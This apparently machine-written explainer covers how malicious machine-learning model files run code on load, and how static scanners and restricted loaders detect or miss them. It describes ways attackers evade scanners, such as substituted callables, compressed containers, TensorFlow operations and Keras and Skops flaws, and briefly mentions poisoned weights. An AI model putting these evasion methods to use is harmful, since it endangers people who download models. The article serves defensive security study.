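# Static and Dynamic Scanning of Machine Learning Model Files

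## How a model file can run code on the machine that loads it

A model file stores a trained machine learning model so that another program, often on someone else's computer, can rebuild and use it. Most people who work with large models download one from a model hub, a public site for sharing model files, instead of training their own from scratch. They then load it with a framework, a software library that builds and runs models, such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or Keras. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Hugging Face Hub alone held more than 2.1 million models.

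Some model files are plain data, but others are closer to programs, and loading one of these can start a process, read private files or open a network connection on the user's machine. Scanners look for harmful files in two ways. Static scanning examines a file's contents without loading it, while dynamic scanning loads and runs the model in an isolated environment and monitors what happens.

### What the file contains

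Most of a model file consists of weights, the numbers produced by training, stored in large arrays called tensors. To use the weights, a program also needs the architecture, which defines the model's layers and how they connect. A file may also contain the state of the training process, so that training can resume, and custom code for unusual layers. A serialization format determines how a program writes a model in memory to a file and rebuilds it from that file. Digregorio and colleagues sort formats by whether the file is enough to restore the whole model, and by whether it describes the model as data or stores program objects directly. Formats that can restore more of the model unaided generally require the loader to do more on the file's instructions.

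Safetensors, which Hugging Face designed to replace the riskier pickle format, restores little besides tensors. According to its documentation, the first eight bytes of a file hold the length of a header. The header, written in JSON, lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and everything after it is raw numbers. The format allows no gaps in that block of numbers, which makes it hard to hide a second kind of file inside. Nothing in the layout can name a function for the loader to call.

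A file that contains only weights needs an architecture from somewhere else, usually in the form of Python code. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) objects that sharing only weights doesn't remove the need for trust, because the user still depends on separately distributed architectures, custom layers and preprocessing code.

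A .keras file is a ZIP archive that stores a model's weights and architecture. According to TensorFlow's *Save, serialize, and export models*, it contains a JSON configuration file, a weights file and a small metadata file. The loader reads the configuration, looks up the layer types named there and builds them with the listed settings. The archive usually contains no code, but a Lambda layer, which wraps an arbitrary Python expression, can include compiled code. Keras refuses to load that code unless the user turns off a setting called "safe mode". This setting is on by default in the loading function documented in Keras' *Whole model saving & loading*, but Digregorio and colleagues found ways to bypass it in 2025.

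TensorFlow's format, SavedModel, is a directory with the computation in one file and the weights in a subfolder. TensorFlow's *Using the SavedModel format* describes the contents as "a complete TensorFlow program". The program is a graph, a list of operations and the data that flows between them, and some of the available operations can access files and the network. TensorFlow's security policy treats using an untrusted model as "equivalent to running untrusted code" and tells users to do it only in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. Under the policy, the risk from a training checkpoint, which holds only values, depends on the code that uses it. If a program builds a file path from a value in the checkpoint, a malicious checkpoint can redirect that path.

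PyTorch files, which end in .pt or .pth, are also ZIP archives. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, most of the numbers are in separate raw files, and a pickle file named data.pkl records how to rebuild the saved object.

### A pickle load, step by step

Pickle is Python's general serialization format. It can save nearly any Python object, including kinds that programmers define themselves, so it cannot have a dedicated instruction for each kind. For a kind without one, the file stores the name of a callable, meaning a function or class, and the arguments to call it with on loading. For instance, a complex number is saved as the name of Python's complex-number class and two ordinary numbers. When Python loads the file, it calls the class with the two numbers to recreate the complex number.

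Comments in Python's source code describe a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine". It is a very simple machine, with no loops and no conditions. It carries out each instruction once, in order, and keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile on which the newest item lies on top. The documentation page for Python's *pickle* includes a harmless file of six instructions, which loads like this:

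1. The opening instruction names a function that hands a line of text to the operating system to run as a command. The loader imports the function and puts it on the stack.
2. Two further instructions put a marker on the stack and, above it, the text "echo hello world".
3. The next gathers everything above the marker into a bundle of arguments.
4. An instruction with the name REDUCE takes the function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back. The words "hello world" appear on the screen.
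5. STOP ends the load and returns whatever lies on top of the stack. Here that is the number 0, the command's signal that it succeeded.

The user asked only to load a file, and the machine ran a command. A different command would have run just as readily.

Pickle stores functions by name, without their code, so a file can call only functions that the loading machine already has. This restriction offers little protection, because every Python installation includes functions that execute any text they receive as code. The victim may not notice the attack. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates a file that prints a message of the attacker's choosing during the load and then returns the sender's original data intact. A model file could likewise run an attacker's code and still load a working model.

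Python's documentation therefore carries a warning at the top of the page: "Only unpickle data you trust." Comments in the source code list, as a change in version 2.3, the "abandonment of any pretense that it might be safe" to load pickles from untrusted parties. That version came out in 2003, long before anyone shared neural networks this way. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) criticizes the still pervasive use of pickle among the major frameworks.

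Since version 2.6, PyTorch has reduced this risk by making restricted loading the default, so its load function permits only an approved set of callables. This set is enough for plain weights, but a file that stores a whole model object will often fail to load. The user must then approve more callables or switch the restriction off. The error message lists both options, with a warning to use them only if the source is trustworthy. PyTorch's documentation recommends switching the restriction off for older files that contain a whole model, so the protection tends to be absent for the files that need the most callables.

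### Loading, inference and training

Digregorio and colleagues distinguish three lifecycle phases, or stages of a model's use, that recur across frameworks. During loading, the framework reads the file from disk and reconstructs the model in memory. During inference, it passes inputs through the model to get predictions, without changing the weights. During training, it adjusts the weights to fit data, which matters for downloaded models because many users train them further on their own data.

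Harmful behaviour can begin in any of these phases. The callable in a pickle runs during loading. A file operation inside a SavedModel graph may not run until the user asks for a prediction, so a tool that examines only loading would miss it.

### System calls

A running program can calculate within its own memory, but it must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, for anything else. Each request to the kernel is a system call. On Linux, a framework uses `openat` to open the weights file. A program uses `connect` to reach a server and `execve` to make its process run a different program, typically after another call has created a new process for that purpose. Multiplying matrices requires no system calls, so a model can do an enormous amount of arithmetic during inference while making very few of them.

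A host effect is an interaction between the running model and the machine outside the model's own memory. These effects become visible in system calls, but the name of a call is seldom enough to judge it. Digregorio and colleagues count opening the weights file and opening the system's list of user accounts as different actions because the paths differ, even though the call is the same. Context also matters. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, give the example of reading the processor's description, which may be a framework checking what hardware it has or an intruder gathering information about the machine.

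### What the attacker is after

In this literature, the attacker publishes a model file to control or steal from the machine that loads it. The attacker may upload the file to a hub, disguised as a useful model, or send it to the victim by email or cloud storage. The attacker has no earlier access to the machine and needs none, because the harmful code runs with all the permissions of the user who loaded the file. Researchers generally assume that the framework is not malicious, though an attacker may misuse its legitimate functions. Ali and Case also assume, realistically, that the attacker can run a file through the public scanners before publishing it.

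They also found such files in circulation. One model on Hugging Face opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker, who can then run commands on that machine. It had gone undetected for three days and had 108 downloads when their tool caught it. Another model surveyed the host and sent information out.

Some attacks target a model's predictions rather than the machine that loads it. In data poisoning, an attacker adds training examples that teach the model a wrong or hidden response. The resulting file behaves normally towards the host, but its weights can produce harmful answers. Neither kind of scanning described here looks for such attacks.

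Some attacks run code on the host in order to change the model's answers. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* presents a technique in which code in a pickle runs at loading and alters the model in memory, for instance so that it gives false medical advice. This harms the people who rely on those answers, and the host may show little sign of the attack.

### Lists and error rates

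Static and dynamic scanners both need a rule for what to flag. A denylist blocks listed items and permits everything else, so it misses any dangerous item that its maintainers have not thought of. PickleScan and ModelScan, two static scanners, use lists of callables or other contents known to be dangerous. An allowlist permits only listed items, so it also rejects harmless items that its maintainers have not thought of. The Python documentation gives an example of a small restricted loader that accepts five harmless built-in classes and rejects every other name.

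A scanner's false-negative rate is the share of malicious files it does not flag, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless files it flags. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and it depends heavily on how rare malicious files are.

Malicious model files seem to be very rare. Ali and Case detected 41 among 105,000 Hugging Face models from the spring of 2026, or about 40 in 100,000, though the true figure could be higher because this counts only what their tool caught. Suppose a hub receives 100,000 files, 40 of them malicious, and a scanner flags 36 of the 40, a false-negative rate of 10%. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,960 harmless files. Only 36 of the roughly 1,036 flagged files are then malicious, a precision of about 3.5%, and reviewers will open some 28 harmless files for each malicious one. If the false-positive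 rate fell to 0.01%, there would be about ten false alarms and precision would rise to 78%.

On a test collection of 100 malicious and 100 harmless files, the original scanner, with its 1% false-positive rate, flags 90 of the malicious files and one of the harmless ones, so its precision is 99%. The precision differs between the two cases only because the mix of files has changed.

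## How scanners and restricted loaders judge a file from its contents

Most static scanners for model files follow the same steps. They identify the format, open any archive, list the instructions inside without executing them, collect the names of the callables they refer to, compare those names with a list, and report the result. A restricted loader also uses a list, but it checks each name while the file is loading and blocks any the list does not allow.

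### From file to report

A file's extension does not reliably indicate its format. A .bin file may hold a bare pickle, a PyTorch ZIP archive, safetensors data or raw numbers. ModelAudit, an open-source scanner from Promptfoo, therefore identifies a file's format from its first bytes, which follow a fixed pattern in many formats. According to Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners*, it then applies the checks for that format, whatever the extension.

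Some files fit more than one format. PyTorch has used several containers. Fickling, Trail of Bits' tool for analysing pickles, recognises eight of them, according to *Fickling* on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. If a scanner and a framework parse the same file as different formats, the scanner may check contents that the framework never loads.

The scanner then unpacks the file. For a current PyTorch file, this means opening the ZIP archive and finding data.pkl. Archives can contain other archives, so ModelAudit opens nested archives down to a set depth and passes each file to the scanner for its type. It also flags entries whose paths would place them outside the destination folder, and files that expand more than a hundredfold, which could exhaust the scanning machine's memory or disk.

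Hugging Face's scanner uses pickletools, a module in Python's standard library that lists a pickle's instructions without executing them. Fickling has its own version of the pickle machine, which works out what each instruction would put on the stack but records function calls instead of making them. From this record, Fickling produces an equivalent, readable Python program.

Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) shows a trace of a short saved list. Instructions push the number 1, the text "2" and a small dictionary onto the stack above a marker, and a final instruction gathers them into the list. The file refers to no callables, so there are no names to check. Fickling still warns that the file may be unsafe, although it found no overtly unsafe code.

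Two instructions import callables. GLOBAL contains the callable's name, while STACK_GLOBAL takes the name from the stack, so the scanner has to work out what the stack holds at that point.

After comparing the names with its list, PickleScan prints the file's location, the dangerous callable and a count of infected files, as PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions* shows. It also returns 0 if it found nothing, 1 if it found malware and 2 if the scan failed, so that other programs can act on the result. An automated pipeline that stops only on a 1 would let through any file whose scan failed.

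### Two harmless files

In *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*, Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (2026) disassemble an ordinary PyTorch model from Hugging Face. Its instructions put the strings "torch" and "Tensor" on the stack, and STACK_GLOBAL combines them into `torch.Tensor`, PyTorch's class for arrays of numbers. This import is normal and harmless in a PyTorch model. PickleScan and ModelScan do not have it on their denylists, and both passed the file.

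Fickling tagged the same file as unsafe, and Hugging Face's own pickle scan marked it as needing attention. `torch.Tensor` is not part of Python's standard library, and Nambiar and colleagues attribute Fickling's result to its incomplete lists of what is safe and unsafe.

The second file is Hugging Face's demonstration pickle, which prints a message and then returns the sender's text. It is a bare pickle, so the scanner has nothing to unpack. The first instruction names `exec`, Python's built-in function for running text as code. The next instructions supply a line of text containing a print command, and REDUCE calls `exec` on it. The sender's text follows, and the load ends.

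Ali and Case count `exec` among the functions that scanners commonly denylist, so a typical denylist scanner flags the file. Fickling also has a rule that marks a call as suspicious if the file never uses its result. That rule applies here because the text that the loader returns doesn't use the result of `exec`.

This file is harmless, but a scanner that compares only names would report it the same way if the text passed to `exec` deleted the user's documents. The flag is still defensible because saving a line of text doesn't require `exec`.

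### How the four scanners differ

The table compares the formats that each scanner covers and the rules it applies.

| Scanner | Formats | Main rule | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Pickle, including pickles in ZIP archives; NumPy arrays | Denylist of callables | None described |
| ModelScan | Pickle, H5 (an older Keras format), SavedModel | Denylist of functions, imports and graph operations | Ranks findings by severity |
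| Fickling | Pickle, including PyTorch containers | Allowlist of imports, in its machine learning mode | Dangerous calls, unused results |
| ModelAudit | 44 scanners for model, archive and configuration formats | Denylists specific to each format | File structure, software versions, weight statistics, leaked passwords |

PickleScan has the narrowest scope, and its list needs constant upkeep. The piwheels page *picklescan* records 19 releases between 6 March 2025 and 2 March 2026, though some may have changed parts of the program other than the list.

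Protect AI, a security company, describes its ModelScan as the first model scanner to support several formats. For a SavedModel, its list has to cover graph operations as well as Python functions. ModelScan ranks its findings from critical to low, according to SourcePulse's *modelscan by protectai*.

Fickling has a general check, which looks for signs of malicious code such as a call to `exec`, and a separate mode for machine learning. The machine learning mode hooks into Python's pickle module and checks every import against an allowlist while the file loads, so it works as a restricted loader. Trail of Bits built the list from 3,000 pickle files in the most popular Hugging Face repositories, after finding that most of them use the same few imports.

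In Trail of Bits' own test, the list blocked every malicious file and allowed 99% of the clean ones. The test was fairly easy, because the clean files came from the same hub as those used to build the list, and Trail of Bits made the malicious ones by injecting payloads into clean files.

ModelAudit has the widest range of rules. Some check a file's structure, such as whether the tensors' positions in a safetensors file follow one another without gaps and stay within the file. Others look for software versions with known flaws. For example, ModelAudit looks for versions of Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, earlier than 0.12.0, because their flaws allowed a crafted file to run code. A version match shows that a known flaw could be present, but not that anyone has exploited it.

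Scanners generally don't check for poisoned weights, but one of ModelAudit's looks for neurons whose weights differ sharply from those of their neighbours. This can be a sign that someone has trained a hidden response into the model. Promptfoo leaves the check off by default for large language models, whose weights naturally vary more.

ModelAudit also reports what it could not check. PyPI's *ModelAudit* gives two examples, a file that the tool read only in part and RAR archives, which it reports as unsupported instead of skipping. Without such notices, a user could mistake an incomplete scan for a clean result.

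Scanners can have security flaws of their own. Chhabria reports in *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit* that Promptfoo filed seven security advisories against existing scanners, including one for a universal bypass.

### What Hugging Face runs

Nambiar and colleagues count two general malware detectors on Hugging Face, ClamAV and VirusTotal, and three scanners made for models: the platform's own pickle scan, JFrog's scanner and Protect AI's Guardian.

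Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* describes a malware scanner that checks every file in a repository after each commit, usually within a few minutes. Each file gets an "ok" or "infected" badge. A file with no badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so a missing badge doesn't show whether the file is safe. If a scanner finds any file unsafe, a warning appears for the whole repository. Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file, after which the repository appears as safe again.

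For pickles, the Hub also lists the imports next to the file and highlights any that look suspicious. Hugging Face had an internal version of this tool before it began collaborating with PickleScan. In its documentation, Hugging Face warns that it maintains the lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis and leaves the final judgement to the user.

Judging whether a flagged file is safe can take a lot of work. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model made with the flair library that had more than a million downloads. Hugging Face's scan marked some of its imports as suspicious. To establish that the model was benign, the researchers reviewed its operations by hand and then read flair's source code to check that those operations were expected, which few people who download a model will do.

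JFrog adds a second check to spare users some of this work. According to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, the scanner first finds models that run code during loading, and a verification system then analyses the code to determine whether it is malicious. The second step is needed because, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes, code inside model weights is not always malicious. This check could in principle clear the file that only prints a message. JFrog also warns that it may judge a model malicious when Hugging Face does not label it "Dangerous", and vice versa.

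Guardian scans pickle, Keras and other model files in public repositories for dangerous contents. Its rules draw on reports from a bounty programme that pays outside researchers for finding flaws in model files. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* puts the number of reports at more than 200.

General antivirus programs have been slower to cover model files. Cisco has announced that ClamAV can now detect dangerous contents in .pt and .pkl files. Hugging Face's page on pickle scanning is out of date: it still describes only two types of scan and states that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits. Coverage is far from complete, however, as ClamAV flagged neither of two malicious models in Nambiar and colleagues' comparison.

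The same researchers uploaded five malicious models to VirusTotal, which runs files through scanners from many vendors, and none of the 64 scanners flagged any of them. Hugging Face has shown VirusTotal's results on its file pages since October 2025. VirusTotal (2025) reported then that it was adding PickleScan, ModelScan and another specialised tool.

Hugging Face does more scanning than some other hubs. Digregorio and colleagues found that Kaggle does not publicly document any malware or pickle scanning of users' uploads. PyTorch Hub fetches models from GitHub rather than hosting them itself.

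### PyTorch's restricted loader

A restricted loader acts on the user's own machine, unlike a badge on a website, which the user can ignore. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting restricts loading to little more than tensors, numbers, text and simple collections.

Kellas and colleagues measured how often this list is too short. They used Fickling to extract the callables from 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickles. In 219 of the 1,426 (15.4%), at least one file referenced a callable that `weights_only` blocks. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month. Only 36 different callables caused all the failures, and many of them came from major libraries such as NumPy.

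Library developers can get around the problem simply by switching off the protection. The flair library does this in its own loading function, so someone who loads a flair model in the documented way gets no restriction, even with a version of PyTorch that restricts loading by default.

Skops lists every type in the file that it does not trust by default, and the user has to approve them before the file will load. Digregorio and colleagues point out that the protection therefore depends partly on how well the user can review that list.

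### PickleBall's policies for each library

Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to replace the single fixed list of allowed callables with one for each kind of model. They reason that a benign pickle needs callables only to rebuild an object and its parts. The source code of the model's library describes those parts, so a program can work out most of the list before anyone opens the file. The user must know which library and model class to expect, and must trust the library.

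The paper includes a toy library that makes a good example. It has a class called Model with one attribute, its weights, which belong to a class called Tensor. Tensor has a special method that tells pickle to restore it by calling a function that reads weights from a file. PickleBall derives the policy as follows:

1. It puts Model in a queue of classes to examine.
2. Model has no special restoring method, so PickleBall adds Model to the callables that a file may import. It then puts Model's subclasses and the types of its attributes in the queue, which brings in Tensor.
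3. Tensor does have a restoring method. PickleBall adds the function named there to the callables that a file may import, and also to a second, stricter list of those it may call.
4. The function's only argument is a file name. This is plain text, which needs no callable, so the queue is empty and the policy is complete.

PickleBall lets a file that is supposed to contain a Model import only two callables and call only one of them. If the file references a function that runs system commands, PickleBall blocks it, even though nobody has listed that function as dangerous.

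Policies for real libraries are much larger. For flair, PickleBall allowed 1,186 imports but only 62 calls, while the flair models in the test named 34 callables and called 6. The analysis tends to permit too much because Python does not require programmers to declare variable types, but the separate, much shorter list of allowed calls limits the resulting harm.

The analysis can also leave out something that a model needs. PickleBall therefore replaces an unapproved import with a stub instead of stopping immediately. The stub is an empty object that raises a security error if anything tries to use it. Twelve of the flair models contained leftover training details that the policy did not cover, but they still loaded because nothing used those details. Kellas and colleagues ran larger test sets on the models that had loaded with stubs, and the results matched those from ordinary loading.

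### What an allowlist stops, and what it stops by mistake

An attacker can get past a denylist by searching the packages that the victim is likely to have installed for a dangerous callable that the list omits. Trail of Bits considers it impossible in practice to list every dangerous callable. This search doesn't work against an allowlist, which blocks any callable that nobody has reviewed.

The protection is only as good as the entries on the list. Trail of Bits therefore set four conditions for an import to count as safe:

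- It cannot run code or lead to code running.
- It cannot read or change the attributes or items of objects.
- It cannot import other Python objects or obtain references to ones already loaded.
- It cannot start another round of deserialization, such as loading a second pickle from within the first.

Most of these conditions concern indirect ways for a file to reach a callable that the list was meant to keep out. For example, a function that only looks up an attribute might give the file this access, even though the function seems harmless.

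Kellas and colleagues say that someone might combine approved callables, or give them unusual arguments, to do something harmful. They knew of no such attack on PickleBall or `weights_only`, but they had no proof that one is impossible.

PickleBall also failed to load 51 of 252 benign models, for reasons that had little to do with security. Of these, 44 came from two versions of YOLO, a family of image recognition models. Kellas and colleagues trace these failures to inconsistent names, because a model may refer to a component by a short name when the policy contains the full one. One audio processing model used a callable from an older version of its library. Two speech models loaded correctly but then opened another pickle during inference, and the policy did not cover its contents.

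Better engineering could fix many of these cases, but others will recur because developers keep renaming and adding components. Like PyTorch, Fickling lets users approve extra callables, and its developers offer to review imports for anyone who is unsure.

### The case for reading the contents

A static scan does not run the attacker's code, so the scanning machine's safety does not depend on a sandbox to contain it. The scanner still has to read hostile input, so ModelAudit limits the size and depth of what it unpacks. ModelAudit also has an option that may load a model to extract its description, which its developers advise using only on trusted files in an isolated environment.

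Reading a file can also reveal code that has not run yet. For example, a scanner can find a known dangerous operation in a SavedModel graph without making a prediction. Ali and Case, whose tool monitors running models, accept that static analysis "remains necessary for payloads that never execute".

Kellas and colleagues' collection included a malicious file of this kind. Its payload was in a part that ordinary loading never reaches, though another malicious file could load that part deliberately. ModelScan missed the payload because it stopped reading before reaching it. A scanner that read the whole file might have found it, but monitoring an ordinary load would not have revealed it.

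Static scanning is also practical because the scanner does not have to get the model working. To run a model, a tester needs the right framework, often in the right version, and suitable input. Kellas and colleagues had to write a separate loading program for each of the 16 libraries in their test. A static scanner can read the name of a flair class without flair installed, though it may need a few packages of its own, as PickleScan does for NumPy arrays.

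Static findings are also easy for a person to check. In ModelAudit's sample report, the most serious finding is a call that could run system commands. The report gives the call's position in the file, byte 28, so a reviewer can go straight there and read what the call would do.

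## Why rules written for one format or framework miss attacks in another

A static rule usually covers one kind of name in one kind of file. A denylist of Python functions does not cover the operations in a TensorFlow graph, and a scan of the weights file misses a script stored next to it. Attacks get past such rules for five reasons. Many callables can do the same harm, a scanner may unpack a file differently from the framework, and attackers can misuse legitimate framework operations. Loaders for supposedly safe formats also have flaws, and some of the code that runs is not in the weights file.

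Ali and Case tested four static scanners on 29 published attack variants, covering substituted callables, unusual packaging and misused TensorFlow operations. They also tested their own tool, ModelShield, which runs a model and monitors its system calls. The table shows how many variants each tool caught.

| Tool | 15 callable substitutions | 10 loading-path cases | 4 TensorFlow attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
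| ModelScan | 7 | 2 | None counted |
| PickleScan | 11 | 3 | Format not supported |
| Fickling | 15 | 3 | Format not supported |
| ModelAudit | 14 | 5 | None counted |
| ModelShield | 15 | 10 | 4 |

These scores don't estimate how many malicious files each tool misses in practice. Ali and Case chose the variants because researchers had published them as ways to evade scanners, so the static tools were likely to do badly. The test also suited ModelShield. In the 25 variants outside TensorFlow, the payload read a private SSH key. Ali and Case picked this payload because it is visible at run time.

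### Many callables with the same effect

Python software contains many callables that can run a command or code. Debuggers, profilers and test tools, for example, have to run code that someone gives them, so an attacker might use any of them in place of a function on a denylist.

All four static scanners caught the same seven substitutions, which include the functions usually found on denylists. PickleScan caught four more, all from Python's standard library. The four it missed are from scientific libraries that many people who load models have installed. ModelAudit missed only one file, on which it stopped responding.

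Fickling caught all 15, but it also marked an ordinary PyTorch model as unsafe for importing `torch.Tensor`. A tool that flags most unfamiliar imports will catch new substitutions but also raise many false alarms.

Nambiar and colleagues found a similar pattern with a model on Hugging Face that opened a shell through a little-known PyPI package. PickleScan, ModelScan, ClamAV, JFrog's scanner and Guardian all passed it. Fickling and Hugging Face's own pickle scan flagged it, but both had also flagged the harmless PyTorch model, so a user could not have used their reports to tell the two files apart. The attack works only on machines that have the package installed, but attackers have alternatives. In October 2025, the researchers counted more than 20 PyPI packages that can open a reverse shell, many of them missing from the scanners' denylists.

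A longer denylist would catch more of these attacks, but it would also flag more harmless files. Ali and Case point out that the same function can be harmless or harmful depending on its arguments and on what happens when it runs.

### Containers that scanner and framework read differently

A correct denylist doesn't help if the scanner never reaches the pickle. The pickle may be compressed, nested inside another archive or stored in an older layout that the framework still accepts. A malformed file can also crash the scanner's parser but load normally in the framework, whose parser is more tolerant or stops reading earlier.

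In Ali and Case's test, five of the ten loading-path cases stored the pickle in compressed form, and no static scanner caught any of those five. Fickling did best on the callables, but it caught only three of the ten loading-path cases because it could not open most of the containers. ModelAudit opened the most containers but still missed half of the cases.

At least one real attack has exploited this gap. The model with the reverse shell that went undetected on Hugging Face for three days used an old PyTorch archive layout, one of the ten cases in the test. Ali and Case know of no real attacker who used that layout earlier. A rule that compared the file's size with the expected size might have caught it, because the weights file was 10.2 kB and the repository was presented as holding a language model with about 300 MB of weights.

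File extensions can cause the same problem. When Digregorio and colleagues uploaded one malicious pickle to Hugging Face with different extensions, the Hub's pickle scan flagged it under some and labelled it "not a pickle" under others.

Some loaders ignore the file extension. The Skops library can generate a description page for a model, and in older versions this feature loaded the model file. If the file was not a ZIP archive, Skops switched to a pickle-based loader without warning, whatever the extension. A scanner that relied on the extension would then have skipped a file that Skops loaded as a pickle. Since version 0.13.0, Skops switches to the pickle-based loader only if the user explicitly allows it.

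### TensorFlow operations put to harmful use

A SavedModel graph can contain file and network operations, and ordinary models need some of them, for instance to restore weights from a checkpoint. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues published TensorAbuse, a set of attacks that combine such operations into a harmful sequence. The malicious file contains no pickle or Python code, and every operation in it is a documented part of TensorFlow.

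The attacks begin during inference, when the user asks for a prediction and TensorFlow carries out the graph's operations. Digregorio and colleagues, in their later paper on dynamic analysis, describe four versions:

- One writes a Python file that takes the place of a widely used library the next time a program imports it.
- One reads a sensitive file, such as a private SSH key, and sends it to the attacker's server.
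- One contacts the attacker's server, which reveals the victim's internet address.
- One adds the attacker's key to the list of keys that may log in to the machine, and sends the attacker the username.

ModelScan reported findings on two of the four attacks because their graphs contained operations for calling other machines. ModelAudit reported findings on all four, but these were for operations that save and restore checkpoints. Ali and Case then ran both scanners on benign models with the same operations and got identical findings, so they did not count the findings as detections. A user who rejected every model with such a finding would be safe from TensorAbuse but would also reject many ordinary models.

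A static scanner could look at the arguments as well as the operations. According to Ali and Case, Zhu and colleagues themselves proposed a tool that would parse the graph, find the operations an attacker could exploit and inspect the file paths and network addresses passed to them. An operation that reads a private key is much more suspicious than one that reads a checkpoint. This should work well when the path is written into the graph, but a graph can also compute a path from other values, and then reading the model file may not be enough to tell where the path leads.

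### CVE-2025-1550, a flaw in a safer format

Keras' safe mode was designed to address the one obvious risk in a .keras file, the code in a Lambda layer. The vulnerability CVE-2025-1550 allowed an attack without one.

Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras hardly checked the kind of Python object it retrieved when looking up a layer type named in a file's configuration. The loader would therefore accept a configuration that named an ordinary Python function from outside Keras in place of a layer. While rebuilding the connections between layers, Keras then called the function with arguments taken from the file. This ran the attacker's command during loading, even though safe mode was on and the file contained only data.

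After the researchers reported the flaw, Keras 3.9 restricted imports to an approved set of modules, mostly its own. Protect AI added a rule to its Guardian scanner for Keras models that contain layers from outside Keras, and Hugging Face cited the flaw's CVE when it announced the new rules.

Several weeks after the disclosure, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their original exploit to Hugging Face, undisguised and with the company's permission. Guardian labelled it "Unsafe". JFrog's scanner and ClamAV reported no issue, and the Hub's pickle scan correctly labelled it "not a pickle" without warning of the exploit. Hugging Face displays the most severe label from any of its scanners, so visitors would still have seen a warning. That warning depended on a single Guardian rule, which Protect AI could write only because the flaw was already public.

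The repair was also soon bypassed. Digregorio and colleagues found that functions inside Keras, which the new list allowed, could turn safe mode off partway through loading. A researcher at JFrog independently found a related attack that used Keras functions to download files. Keras then added a check on the type of each imported object and a denylist of its own risky utilities.

Keras also accepted the safe mode setting for files in H5, its older format, but ignored it, so code in a Lambda layer ran anyway. Google's security team declined to fix this and told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The Keras developers disagreed, and in version 3.11.3 they extended safe mode to H5 files.

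Keras's safe mode protects users less than they had reason to expect. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. When shown code that loaded a Keras model with safe mode off, 44 worried that it might run arbitrary code, compared with only eight when safe mode was on. The survey is too small to represent practitioners in general, but the difference is large.

### What the hub scanners reported

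The CVE-2025-1550 upload was part of a wider test of Hugging Face's scanners. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded exploits for three flaws in Keras and three in Skops. Each exploit opened a shell. For comparison, they added Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer, a harmful one, or no Lambda layer. ClamAV reported no issue for any file, and the pickle scan labelled them all "not a pickle". The table gives the other results.

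| Uploaded file | Protect AI | JFrog | Label shown by the Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550 exploit (.keras) | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Exploit that turns off safe mode (.keras) | Suspicious | Stuck in the queue | None |
| Harmful Lambda layer (H5) | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmful Lambda layer (.keras) | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Lambda layer (both formats) | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
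| No Lambda layer (both formats) | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| Two Skops exploits (.skops) | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Malicious pickle with a .skops extension | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The Lambda results show that a rule can detect a feature of the format instead of harmful behavior. Protect AI flagged a Lambda layer that did nothing and passed another, in the same format, that opened a shell. JFrog caught both harmful layers, but it also reported malicious code in the harmless ones.

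The results for Skops are more worrying. Hugging Face introduced Skops as a secure way to share scikit-learn models, yet none of its scanners supported the format. Protect AI reported "No issue", the same result it gave for a Keras model that it had checked and found harmless. The Hub then labelled both exploits "Safe". With a label such as "format not supported", users would at least have known that no scanner had checked the files.

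These labels affect what people do, since 39 of the 53 survey respondents said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a hub with built-in scanners. The test covers only a handful of files, with one exploit for each flaw. It shows particular gaps as they stood in 2025, and it cannot be used to estimate any scanner's error rate.

### Flaws around Skops, safetensors and NeMo

Digregorio and colleagues found that, in the two .skops exploits, the Skops loader used parts of the file that did not appear in the list of untrusted types shown to the user. A user could review the list carefully, approve a harmless type and still run the attacker's code. Skops version 0.12.0 fixed both flaws.

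A safetensors file can't make its own loader call a function, but it can still be part of an attack if another library does more with the contents than that loader does. In January 2026, Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described flaws of this kind in three libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, which researchers at Apple and a Swiss university developed. Uni2TS and FlexTok work only with safetensors, while NeMo has its own format, an archive with a configuration file and the weights.

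All three libraries read a description of the model from its metadata and passed it to Hydra, a configuration tool maintained by Meta, to create the objects named in it. Hydra would call any function named in the description, not only the classes the developers intended. The flaw in NeMo had existed since at least 2020, and more than 700 models on Hugging Face used NeMo's format. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no attacks exploiting these flaws, and the developers of all three libraries have fixed them.

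A scanner that looks only for pickles has nothing to examine in these files. Unit 42 also noted that Hugging Face did not flag safetensors or NeMo files as potentially unsafe. That is reasonable based on the formats alone, but the risk depends on which library loads the files.

### Code beside the weights

Many new models need Python code that the framework does not include, such as a new way of handling word order. Their developers put this code in the repository next to the weights. Hugging Face's transformers library requires the user to allow this code with the `trust_remote_code` setting, then downloads the Python files and runs them with all the user's permissions.

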